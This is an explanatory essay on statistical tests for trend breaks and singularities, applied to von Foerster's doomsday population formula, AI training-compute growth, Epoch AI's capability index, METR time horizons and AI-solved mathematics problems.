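AI shares fell much further in 2026. By late November Nvidia was about 48% below its peak, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (CFi.CN, 2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) describes another fall on 4 December. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) examined AI shares in May and concluded that parts of the market showed bubble-like behaviour. They recommended the LPPL as one of several diagnostics and warned that it needs careful calibration. They didn't predict a date, so the later fall can't count as a success or failure for the LPPL.

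Economists in Cambridge and London used a language model to score about 796,000 articles published by *The Economist* over 170 years. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that their index put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%. The economists also found that the press "cries wolf". According to CFi.CN, the articles implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7% of the time. The index identifies periods when journalists are much more worried than usual, and it detected 74% of past bubble periods.

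### The doomsday date of November 2026

Forecasters have also fitted singularities to much longer histories than those of any market. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published the most famous example in the journal *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted about two dozen estimates of the world's population, covering nearly 2,000 years, with this formula:

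N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The formula makes the population infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives 1.5 billion people with 128 years left, 2.9 billion with 64, 5.8 billion with 32, and 11.5 billion with 16.

The mechanism resembles the one behind the crash hazard. If a larger population is better at producing food and technology, its growth rate will rise with its size. In this formula the number of people added each year is roughly proportional to the square of the population, which produces a singularity. Von Foerster and colleagues used the date to argue that societies would have to control population growth deliberately, though they did not expect an infinite number of people.

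The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the formula with modern United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than 30 years after publication, anyone who compared the forecast with the actual population would have found the forecast too low most of the time. The population fell below the formula's prediction only around 1994.

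The growth rate showed that the formula was failing about two decades before the population fell below the curve. Population growth peaked at slightly over 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed, but the formula required growth of 1.9% in 1975, 2.7% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth dropped below the required rate in about 1975 and was only 1.3% by 2000.

The main reason was that women had fewer children, about five each on average in the 1960s and slightly more than two now. Child mortality fell, education and incomes rose, and contraception became widely available, so more resources no longer meant larger families. The formula had no term for this change, and 2,000 years of population totals contained almost no evidence of it. The stated uncertainty of 5.5 years in the date covered only the error in fitting the formula, assuming growth would keep following it.

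### Later dates for the same singularity

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) applied related curves to population, world output and share prices. They found a common critical time of 2052, give or take 10 years, and expected an abrupt change to a new regime around then.

They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before the date they predicted. They argued that growth in real systems slows before reaching a singularity, and that 80 years is only about 4% of the period they studied, so in their view the transition had already begun. But if a slowdown 80 years early doesn't count against the forecast, population data can hardly count against it before the predicted date.

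Growth since 2000 has not followed a power law with a singularity in 2052. On such a curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. That time halved from 52 years in 2000 to 26 in 2026, so the growth rate should have doubled. Instead, population growth fell from about 1.3% to below 1% a year, and world output continued to grow at roughly 3%. Log-periodic oscillations could account for a temporary slowdown, but adding them makes the curve more flexible and the forecast harder to test.

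Both fits treat history as a smooth curve with separate errors around it. In reality shocks carry over: a plague that kills a third of a population leaves fewer parents in the next generation. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, added random variation of this kind to a model of world output back to 10,000 BCE. Without the random part, output Y grows at the rate

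s × Y^B + δ

where s, B and δ are numbers estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B and s are positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands. With B at one half, for example, and δ small enough to ignore, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 41%.

Because the model includes random shocks, it produces a range of possible histories. In Roodman's main fit, nearly all of them reach a singularity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not take infinite output literally. The model leaves out natural resources, and he showed that including them can lead to a collapse instead. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicts. The random shocks make the uncertainty more realistic only if the same rule still governs growth, and the fall in births suggests that it no longer governs population growth.

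All three fits depend on figures for periods without censuses or national accounts. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*, traces widely used population estimates to their sources and finds that many are little better than guesses. Early output figures are even less reliable. The economist J. Bradford DeLong inferred the early incomes in one commonly used series partly from population growth, so the series' agreement with the population record is not independent evidence.

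Errors in these figures would not necessarily cancel out. A historian who has reliable numbers for two distant dates may fill the gap with a smooth curve, and anyone who later fits a model to the data will be treating those interpolated points as observations. Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the early data are too unreliable to establish continuous acceleration. The data are also compatible with long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by jumps when people adopted farming and later industry. If growth followed that pattern, it could speed up again after another such change, but forecasters could not work out the date from the earlier jumps.

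## Trend-break tests and the history of AI training compute

If growth comes in steady stretches separated by jumps, as Garfinkel suggested for the world economy, a forecaster needs a way to find the dates when the pace changed. AI training compute is a good series for testing such methods because the record goes back to the 1950s, researchers have announced several breaks in it, and data from later models show which of the announced trends lasted.

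### Searching for the date

To allow for one break, an analyst replaces the straight line on a logarithmic chart with a line that bends at a date τ:

log C(t) = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ)

C is training compute, b is the slope before the break, and d is the change in slope after it. For any break date τ, a computer finds the best a, b and d by solving linear equations. It repeats this for every possible date and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. A common variant fits two separate lines, so the level can also jump at the break. Analysts usually exclude dates near the ends of the series, often the first and last 15%, because a line can closely fit almost any two or three points.

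The F-statistic measures how much the bend improves the fit:

F(τ) = (S₀ − S(τ)) / [S(τ)/(n − 3)]

S₀ is the squared error of the unbroken line, S(τ) is the squared error of the line that bends at τ, and n is the number of observations. If the analyst chose τ in advance, perhaps because a new kind of chip went on sale that year, F would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time in a large sample with independent errors. But an analyst who searches for the break reports the largest F among all the dates tried, which exceeds 3.84 by chance more often.

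The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the thresholds in 1993 and slightly corrected the table in 2003. These are the 5% thresholds for a search over the middle 70% of a series. For two coefficients, the thresholds apply to twice the F-statistic.

| Coefficients that may change | Date chosen in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 |

An analyst who searches for the break date but keeps the threshold of 3.84 will find a break in about a third of series that have none. Andrews's threshold of 8.68 allows for the search. The ordinary formula, which assumes the date was chosen in advance, would put the chance of a result that high at about 3 in 1,000 when there is no break. Andrews's table applies to testing, for example, whether average yearly growth changed. Testing for a bend in a line fitted against time requires a different table,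 which must also allow for the search.

### Errors that accumulate

These thresholds assume independent errors. In a random walk the errors accumulate, so the series can look like two straight lines joined at a bend, much as random walks produced false oscillations in the crash studies.

The effect is large even when the analyst doesn't search for a break date. If an analyst fits separate lines to the first 50 and last 50 of 100 observations from a random walk that drifts upwards at a constant average rate, the ordinary formula understates the uncertainty in the slopes about ninefold, and the analyst finds a significant change about four times in five. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold described this problem in 1995 and called it a "spurious break". When the analyst also searches for the date, the chosen date tends to be near the middle of the series.

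One remedy is to test the changes between observations instead of the levels, since the changes in a random walk are independent. But each change contains the measurement errors of two observations. AI compute data probably contain both independent measurement errors and lasting shocks. A wrong guess about one model's compute need not affect the next guess, but a company that buys an unusually large cluster of chips will train several models on it.

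### What BIC leaves uncorrected

Many analysts use BIC to decide whether to include a break. If the break date counts as a parameter, a bend adds two parameters, so it must improve the fit term by 2 × ln n. That is 9.2 points for 100 observations but only 6 for 20. With fewer than 77 observations, the required improvement is below Andrews's threshold of 8.68, so BIC can be too lenient in short series, where a false break is most likely. BIC is even more lenient if the analyst forgets to count the break date.

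BIC in its usual form also assumes independent errors, and it doesn't account for choices the analyst made before the search, such as which models to include, which year to start from and which outliers to drop.

A series may also have several breaks. If growth speeds up and later slows by the same amount, a test for a single break can miss both changes. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding multiple breaks in 1998 and 2003. With 100 observations, there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks, but they all use the same set of about 5,000 possible segments. The method fits each segment once and then finds the combination with the smallest total error.

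Bai and Perron also supplied thresholds for adding breaks one at a time. For one changing coefficient, the threshold rises from about 8.6 for the first break to 10.1 for the second, because a series with one break has two segments to search for another. Their method also gives a confidence interval for each break date. Neither the thresholds nor the intervals help much when each segment has only a few observations.

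### The 3.4-month doubling

The table lists the main estimates of how fast training compute has grown.

| Estimate | Systems included | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 milestone systems | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 milestone systems, without the largest | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
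| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 unusually large systems | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Models among the ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Language models among the five largest | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, produced the first estimate of growth in AI training compute to attract wide attention. It found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. The analysis included only systems with enough published detail to estimate their compute, and OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size have little effect on the trend, because a 300,000-fold increase is about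 18 doublings. A threefold error at one end would change the doubling time from 3.4 months to about 3.1 or 3.7.

OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, which made 2012 a trend break. It warned that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth after 2012 would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. Its own figures implied a limit, because the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. At tenfold growth a year, a $5 million purchase would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, unless chips became much cheaper.

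The trend broke down sooner than that. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. A doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a more than 500-fold increase over that period.

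Sevilla's group roughly reproduced OpenAI's result when they refitted the period from September 2012 to December 2017 with 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had used. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months, but the 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months they found for the whole decade. Five years of data was too little to distinguish a very fast trend from a moderately fast one with some giant systems near the end.

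### Three eras, one of them chosen by eye

Sevilla and colleagues compiled a list of 123 milestone systems. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one other condition, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in an important product. The researchers relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations.

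"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the record into a slow era before 2010, a Deep Learning Era after it, and a Large-Scale Era that began in late 2015. The change around 2010 is the best supported, since the 95% intervals for the doubling time are far apart, at 17 to 29 months before it and 4 to 9 months after. The exact date is unclear, but moving it from 2010 to 2012 changes the later doubling time by only about 0.1 months. Computing budgets also began to grow much faster than chips improved, which is a plausible cause of the change.

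The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is much weaker. The researchers picked out the unusually large systems by looking at the chart, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection, 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. If all the systems followed a single bell curve, 22% would lie above that threshold. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 did, or 24%, so the split doesn't show that the largest systems formed a separate group.

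A better argument for the split is that training compute for the remaining systems grew at the same pace before and after 2016, while a few large companies began to spend far more. But removing the largest systems after 2016 makes the rest more likely to fit the earlier trend. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that other interpretations were possible and that they were not confident in the distinction.

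GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, provides a rough test of the three doubling times. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2 × 10^25 operations, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in May 2020. Starting from GPT-3, the 9.9-month doubling time of the large-scale trend gives about 3 × 10^24 for GPT-4, roughly a sixth of Epoch's estimate. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives about 3 × 10^26, some 14 times the estimate. The 5.7-month doubling time for ordinary systems gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is very close, although that trend excluded giant models like GPT-4.

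### The slowdown of 2018

By 2024, Epoch AI had more than three times as many compute estimates for the period since 2010. It fitted a single exponential, an exponential whose growth rate changes, an exponential with a jump, and a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. It chose each break date by BIC and required at least ten AI models on either side of the break.

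For all 333 notable models, the tests gave different results on whether growth had sped up. An ordinary significance test favoured a bend in December 2018, since chance alone would produce so large an improvement in fit about 1% of the time. The fit term improved by about 11 points, which also exceeds Andrews's critical value of 8.68, though that value is only a rough guide for a bent line. But BIC favoured the unbroken line, because Epoch AI's scoring applied a penalty of about 17 points for the bend, more than the improvement in fit.

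Resampling showed that the data barely constrained the break. Its date ranged from 2013 to 2023, and growth after it ranged from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. The trend with a break also predicted the compute of held-out AI models no better than a simple exponential did. Epoch AI kept the simple exponential, with growth of 4.1-fold a year, but could not rule out an acceleration.

For models among the ten largest when released, the evidence pointed to a slowdown instead. BIC favoured a bend in 2018 by 38 points, and it favoured a bend in all 1,000 resamples. Varying the cut-off from the top five to the top 20 made little difference to the growth rate over the whole period or to the preference for a break. Lohn (2023) defined the frontier differently, as models within 10% of the previous record, and also found slower growth after about 2017.

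The growth rate after 2018 was less certain because the estimate depended on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Estimated growth after the bend was 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them. Excluding them also reduced the bend's BIC advantage to 21 points. If the line could jump as well as bend, the estimate without them was 4.8-fold. Over five years, compute growing 4.8-fold a year would increase more than six times as much as compute growing 3.3-fold.

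Both AlphaGo systems date from 2017. They were at the end of the series when OpenAI fitted its line in 2018, so they pulled the slope up and helped produce an exceptionally fast trend. In Epoch AI's longer series they were close to the break, and they account for part of the later slowdown because they made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

Data on Google DeepMind's AI models show why BIC needs a second check. Trends with a break scored 26 to 34 points better on BIC than an unbroken line, depending on the form of the break. Epoch AI then divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The unbroken line had the smallest average error, so Epoch kept it. This check is useful but limited, because most held-out models fall between others in time, whereas a forecaster has to predict beyond the latest one.

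Language models had a separate trend break in about mid-2020. The training compute of the largest ones had grown very quickly until then, but growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. That rate has lasted, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

### Errors in the newest estimates

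The record has become harder to extend because leading companies seldom publish their training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models had usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took far fewer, and that much of the recent improvement in ability came from better algorithms.

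backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started an online discussion of the disclosure that gives an idea of the size of the errors. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models and now thought that at least some of them had used less than a third of that. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26. A similar correction came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model.

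If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute threefold, the estimated growth rate would not change, because the whole line would move up by the same amount on a log scale. A bias that begins partway through the series is more harmful because it changes the slope. Suppose true compute grows fivefold a year for six years, and an analyst has seven annual estimates, the last two of which are three times too high. A line fitted to all seven gives growth of about 6.1-fold a year, but a line fitted to the last three gives 8.7-fold. The error only slightly inflates the long-run trend, but it makes growth appear to have sped up recently when it did not.

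The same kind of error can hide a real change. If growth slows from fivefold to 1.7-fold in the latest year, and the newest estimate is three times too high, the chart will show another year of fivefold growth until someone corrects the estimate.

A change in what analysts count can have a similar effect. Reasoning models go through an extra stage of training. Epoch AI found that compute for this stage had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the earlier stage grew four- to fivefold a year. At first the extra stage was too small to affect the total. Once it becomes a large share, analysts who include it will see growth speed up, but those who leave it out may not.

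The data may also be missing large models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If companies have trained larger models without revealing enough to estimate their training compute, growth at the frontier will seem to slow down even if it has not.

Measurements from the companies avoid the guesswork. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a two-line fit in which the loss falls 7.1 times as fast after a break in February 2026. Epoch AI had earlier dated a speed-up in its capability index to April 2024.

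With 13 observations, the BIC penalty for adding a bend is only 5.1 points, which makes it a lenient test, though a sevenfold change in slope may well pass a stricter one. A more serious concern is that the observations may not be independent. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep training existing base models instead of starting from scratch each time. If so, several of the models since February could share one unusually good base model, and the steep second line would reflect fewer separate successes than it has points.

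## Evidence that AI capabilities sped up in 2024

The April 2024 date comes from a December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Before that month, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year, and afterwards it rose by about 15. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but not until October 2024. A 40% speed-up would cut a doubling time of seven months to five.

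### Seventeen record-setting models

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model. It fitted a line with one bend to their scores, and 8 April 2024 fitted best of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend.

The bent line beat a single straight line by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC, with the break date counted as a parameter. Before the penalty for extra parameters, the bend improved the fit term by about 9.2 points, slightly more than Andrews's threshold of 8.68 for a date found by searching. With only 17 observations, that is moderate evidence of a break. Epoch AI also expressed the BIC result as a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data should multiply the odds of a break by 5.7. Someone who had given a break a 20% chance would raise that to 59%.

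To check the result, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the frontier models. Each sample repeated some models and left out about a third. The trend with a bend had the better AIC score in 90% of the samples and the better BIC score in about 80%. The samples also gave a range for each estimate.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
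| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The growth rate before the break is less reliable than the rate after it. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before 8 April 2024, and four of those six appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. The best score rose from 104 with DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, which is faster than the rate after the break. GPT-4 then held the top score for almost a year, the longest run on record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), until Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than a point in February 2024. The pre-break average of 8 points a year therefore combines a period of fast growth with one of almost none, and some of the speed-up in 2024 may be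 the end of a pause.

The early scores are also very uncertain. Gopher's range is 82 to 110 and GPT-4's is 115 to 133, and Epoch AI advises caution with pre-2023 estimates. If the earliest models were weaker than estimated, growth before 2024 was faster and the speed-up smaller. Epoch AI reports that excluding pre-2023 models does not change its conclusions much, but the earlier rate then depends mainly on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

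### False alarms in simulated progress

Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years. Their capabilities rise at a steady rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then at a multiple of that rate, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the original pace. Each model is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities from these scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and reported a speed-up if the slope after the bend was large enough relative to the slope before it.

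With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. The size of the speed-up had surprisingly little effect.

The researchers also generated data in which progress never sped up. The method reported a speed-up in 38% of these cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% with the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles in 20 out of 100 periods, and that the method detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms will be right. That share would be 64% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 32% at the highest.

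The false-alarm rate is probably so high because the method uses only the ratio of the two slopes. It does not test whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, and when the bend falls near the end of the record, a few models determine the second slope. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Epoch AI's introduction to the method gives the figure of two to three months without the false-alarm rate, though it does warn that real accelerations may be more gradual than the sudden one in the simulations.

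On real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards. This was just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so it did not count as a speed-up. A ratio of 2.05 would have been almost equally weak evidence, because the method produces so many false alarms. The simulated noise was also independent from one model to the next, so the simulations would rarely produce a year-long pause like the one after GPT-4. The false-alarm rate for real AI progress could therefore be even higher. The December 2025 analysis is better evidence because it penalised the extra parameters.

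### Deleting models at random

Analysts on an online forum ran their own comparisons of trends in METR's time horizons. One fitted a straight line, a quadratic curve and a line with one bend to the logarithm of the horizon. The line with one bend had the best AIC score. The bend fell in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April 2024 for the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

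Another analyst found that BIC also favoured a bend, then refitted the lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the resulting dates for the bend fell between late February and early May 2024, about half a year before the October 2024 break that Epoch AI found in the same measure. About one in 20 fell before 2023.

Random deletion can show whether one or two unusual models produce the bend, but not whether the bend arose by chance from errors that accumulate. If a random walk happens to bend in the middle, deleting a fifth of its points will leave the bend in place, because the remaining points follow the same path. Deletion also cannot reveal an error that affects every model, such as a set of tasks that is unusually easy for AI at certain lengths. Epoch AI's resampling has the same limits.

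### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight curves by their predictions on four measures:

- The ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- A mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from several competitions and benchmarks.
- An index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

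In the formulas below, t is the time in years since the first observation, and a computer estimates the other quantities.

| Curve | Formula | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a change of pace |
| Optional bend | One line, or two that meet at a break, whichever BIC favours | Constant pace on each side |
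| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, the exponential curve stands for much faster than exponential growth in the horizon itself.

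The researchers prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like fast progress. The first version included only models that set a record on release, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day, so it stayed flat between records. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next.

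They tested the curves with expanding windows. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added the next model to the fitting data, refitted the curve and measured its errors again, repeating this until the end of the record. The main score, chosen in advance, was the errors over the following six months. They also calculated errors for the next model alone and over three, nine and 12 months.

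Finally, they checked whether the winner depended on a single observation. They removed one model at a time or, in the daily versions, one block containing a tenth of the days, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. With 20 models, beating the winner after one deletion is enough to qualify, so only curves that do clearly worse than the winner are excluded.

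Three of the measures (the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence that progress sped up rather than following one straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting a separate trend to reasoning models performed best across the three. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they arrived and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held for all four versions of the data. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the study could not determine how fast progress is now growing.

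These tests are much harder to pass than a comparison of BIC scores, but neighbouring windows overlap, as they do in crash fits, so the tests provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. Only three full six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication. The earliest ECI windows also end before the first reasoning models came out, so those windows contain no data for the second line.

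On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained their models. The data also include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily go undetected.

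### Reasoning models and the date of the break

A known technical change makes the break more credible. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers were using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and were letting models use more computing power on each question. These changes are a reason to expect faster progress, and analysts can split the data at the release date instead of searching for a breakpoint.

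The researchers still chose this split after they had seen the scores. By April 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had pulled ahead, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include such a split among the candidate curves. If GPT-4o or larger data centres had come just before the rise instead, someone could have proposed a split there. The expanding windows test how well each curve's parameters predict new data, but they do not correct for hindsight in the choice of curves.

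The dates don't match well either. Epoch AI's 90% range for the break in the ECI ended on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning models appeared. A sudden jump in scores could explain the gap. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and o1-mini's score in the December 2025 data was about 4 points above the previous best. Two lines with those slopes that are 4 points apart in September 2024 cross in March 2024. A trend fitted as two connected lines can't include a jump, so its break would fall near that crossing point even if nothing changed until September.

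But some of the gain probably came earlier. In May 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored almost 6 points more than Claude 3 Opus had in February, although the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers for some time before releasing models that reason at length.

Scores from after the December 2025 analysis help to distinguish a lasting change from a lucky run. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in that analysis, with 154 points in November 2025. Growth of 8 points a year would have raised the record to 162 by November 2026, and growth of 15 points a year would have raised it to 169. The record in November 2026 was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The 2025 and 2026 scores may not be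 exactly comparable, because Epoch AI has moved the index to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry) explains. However, the slower trend would fit the new record only if the change in method had added 12 points.

The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three independent measures, because they score many of the same models and the ECI shares some mathematics benchmarks with the mathematics index. All three also concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on these fields, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results no program can reliably mark, such as writing a persuasive essay or managing a difficult negotiation.

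The evidence for a lasting speed-up in mathematics and programming is therefore good, though the exact month it began is uncertain. Epoch AI's measures give little evidence either way for other abilities.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a full year, so the new pace is 16 times as fast. An analyst doesn't need to fit a curve to see a change this large, and no choice of break date or penalty for extra parameters could make it disappear.

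A raw count of newly solved problems can still be too high. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website devoted to the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had updated the list. Such delays are less likely with the 100 most-discussed problems, because so many people follow them. Even if a third of the 32 did not belong in the count, the pace would still be more than ten times the old record.

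djbinder found no evidence that AI succeeds mainly on counterexamples, an easier kind of result that disproves a general statement with a single case. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share, 21%, for the 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October 2026.

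The number of attempts has also increased greatly. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, each of which took an average of three hours of ordinary computing. Mathematicians have never been able to try thousands of major problems at once, so the count reflects more attempts as well as greater ability.

The number of problems an AI solves can rise suddenly even if its ability grows steadily. Suppose that an AI's mathematical ability grows by 14 points a year, and that most of the famous open problems have difficulties between 165 and 180 on the same scale. The AI will solve almost none of them until it reaches 165, and then most of them within about 13 months. Open problems are especially likely to cluster because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones, leaving those just beyond human reach.

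The count is therefore very strong evidence that something changed in mathematics in 2026, but it is little evidence of whether the underlying ability accelerated, in that year or in 2024. It is also a poor basis for predicting when AI will have solved the other 68 problems. At 32 every six months, that would take about 13 months, but only if they are no harder than the ones AI has already solved.

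## Exponential, superexponential and S-shaped fits to AI time horizons

A speed-up in AI progress in 2024 could have been a one-time switch to a faster steady pace, part of a continuing acceleration, or the steep middle of an S-curve that later levels off. Forecasters have debated this mostly using METR's time horizons, because a horizon in hours or months is easier to relate to real jobs than an index score.

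### Curves that agree about the past

Four curves are common in this debate. H is the time horizon and t is the time since a starting date.

| Curve | Formula | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H₀ × 2^(t/T) | The doubling time stays at T |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | ln H = a + bt + ct², with c above 0 | The doubling time keeps shrinking, but H stays finite |
| Hyperbolic | H = C/(t_s − t)^q | H becomes infinite at t_s |
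| Logistic (S-shaped) | H = L/[1 + e^(−k(t − t_i))] | Growth slows after the inflection at t_i, and H levels off at L |

Some forecasters describe superexponential growth with a simpler rule, which makes each doubling shorter than the last by a fixed percentage. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take this many months:

T × [1 − (1 − s)^n] / s

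The total never exceeds T/s, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite at that date. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and the horizon starts at one hour.

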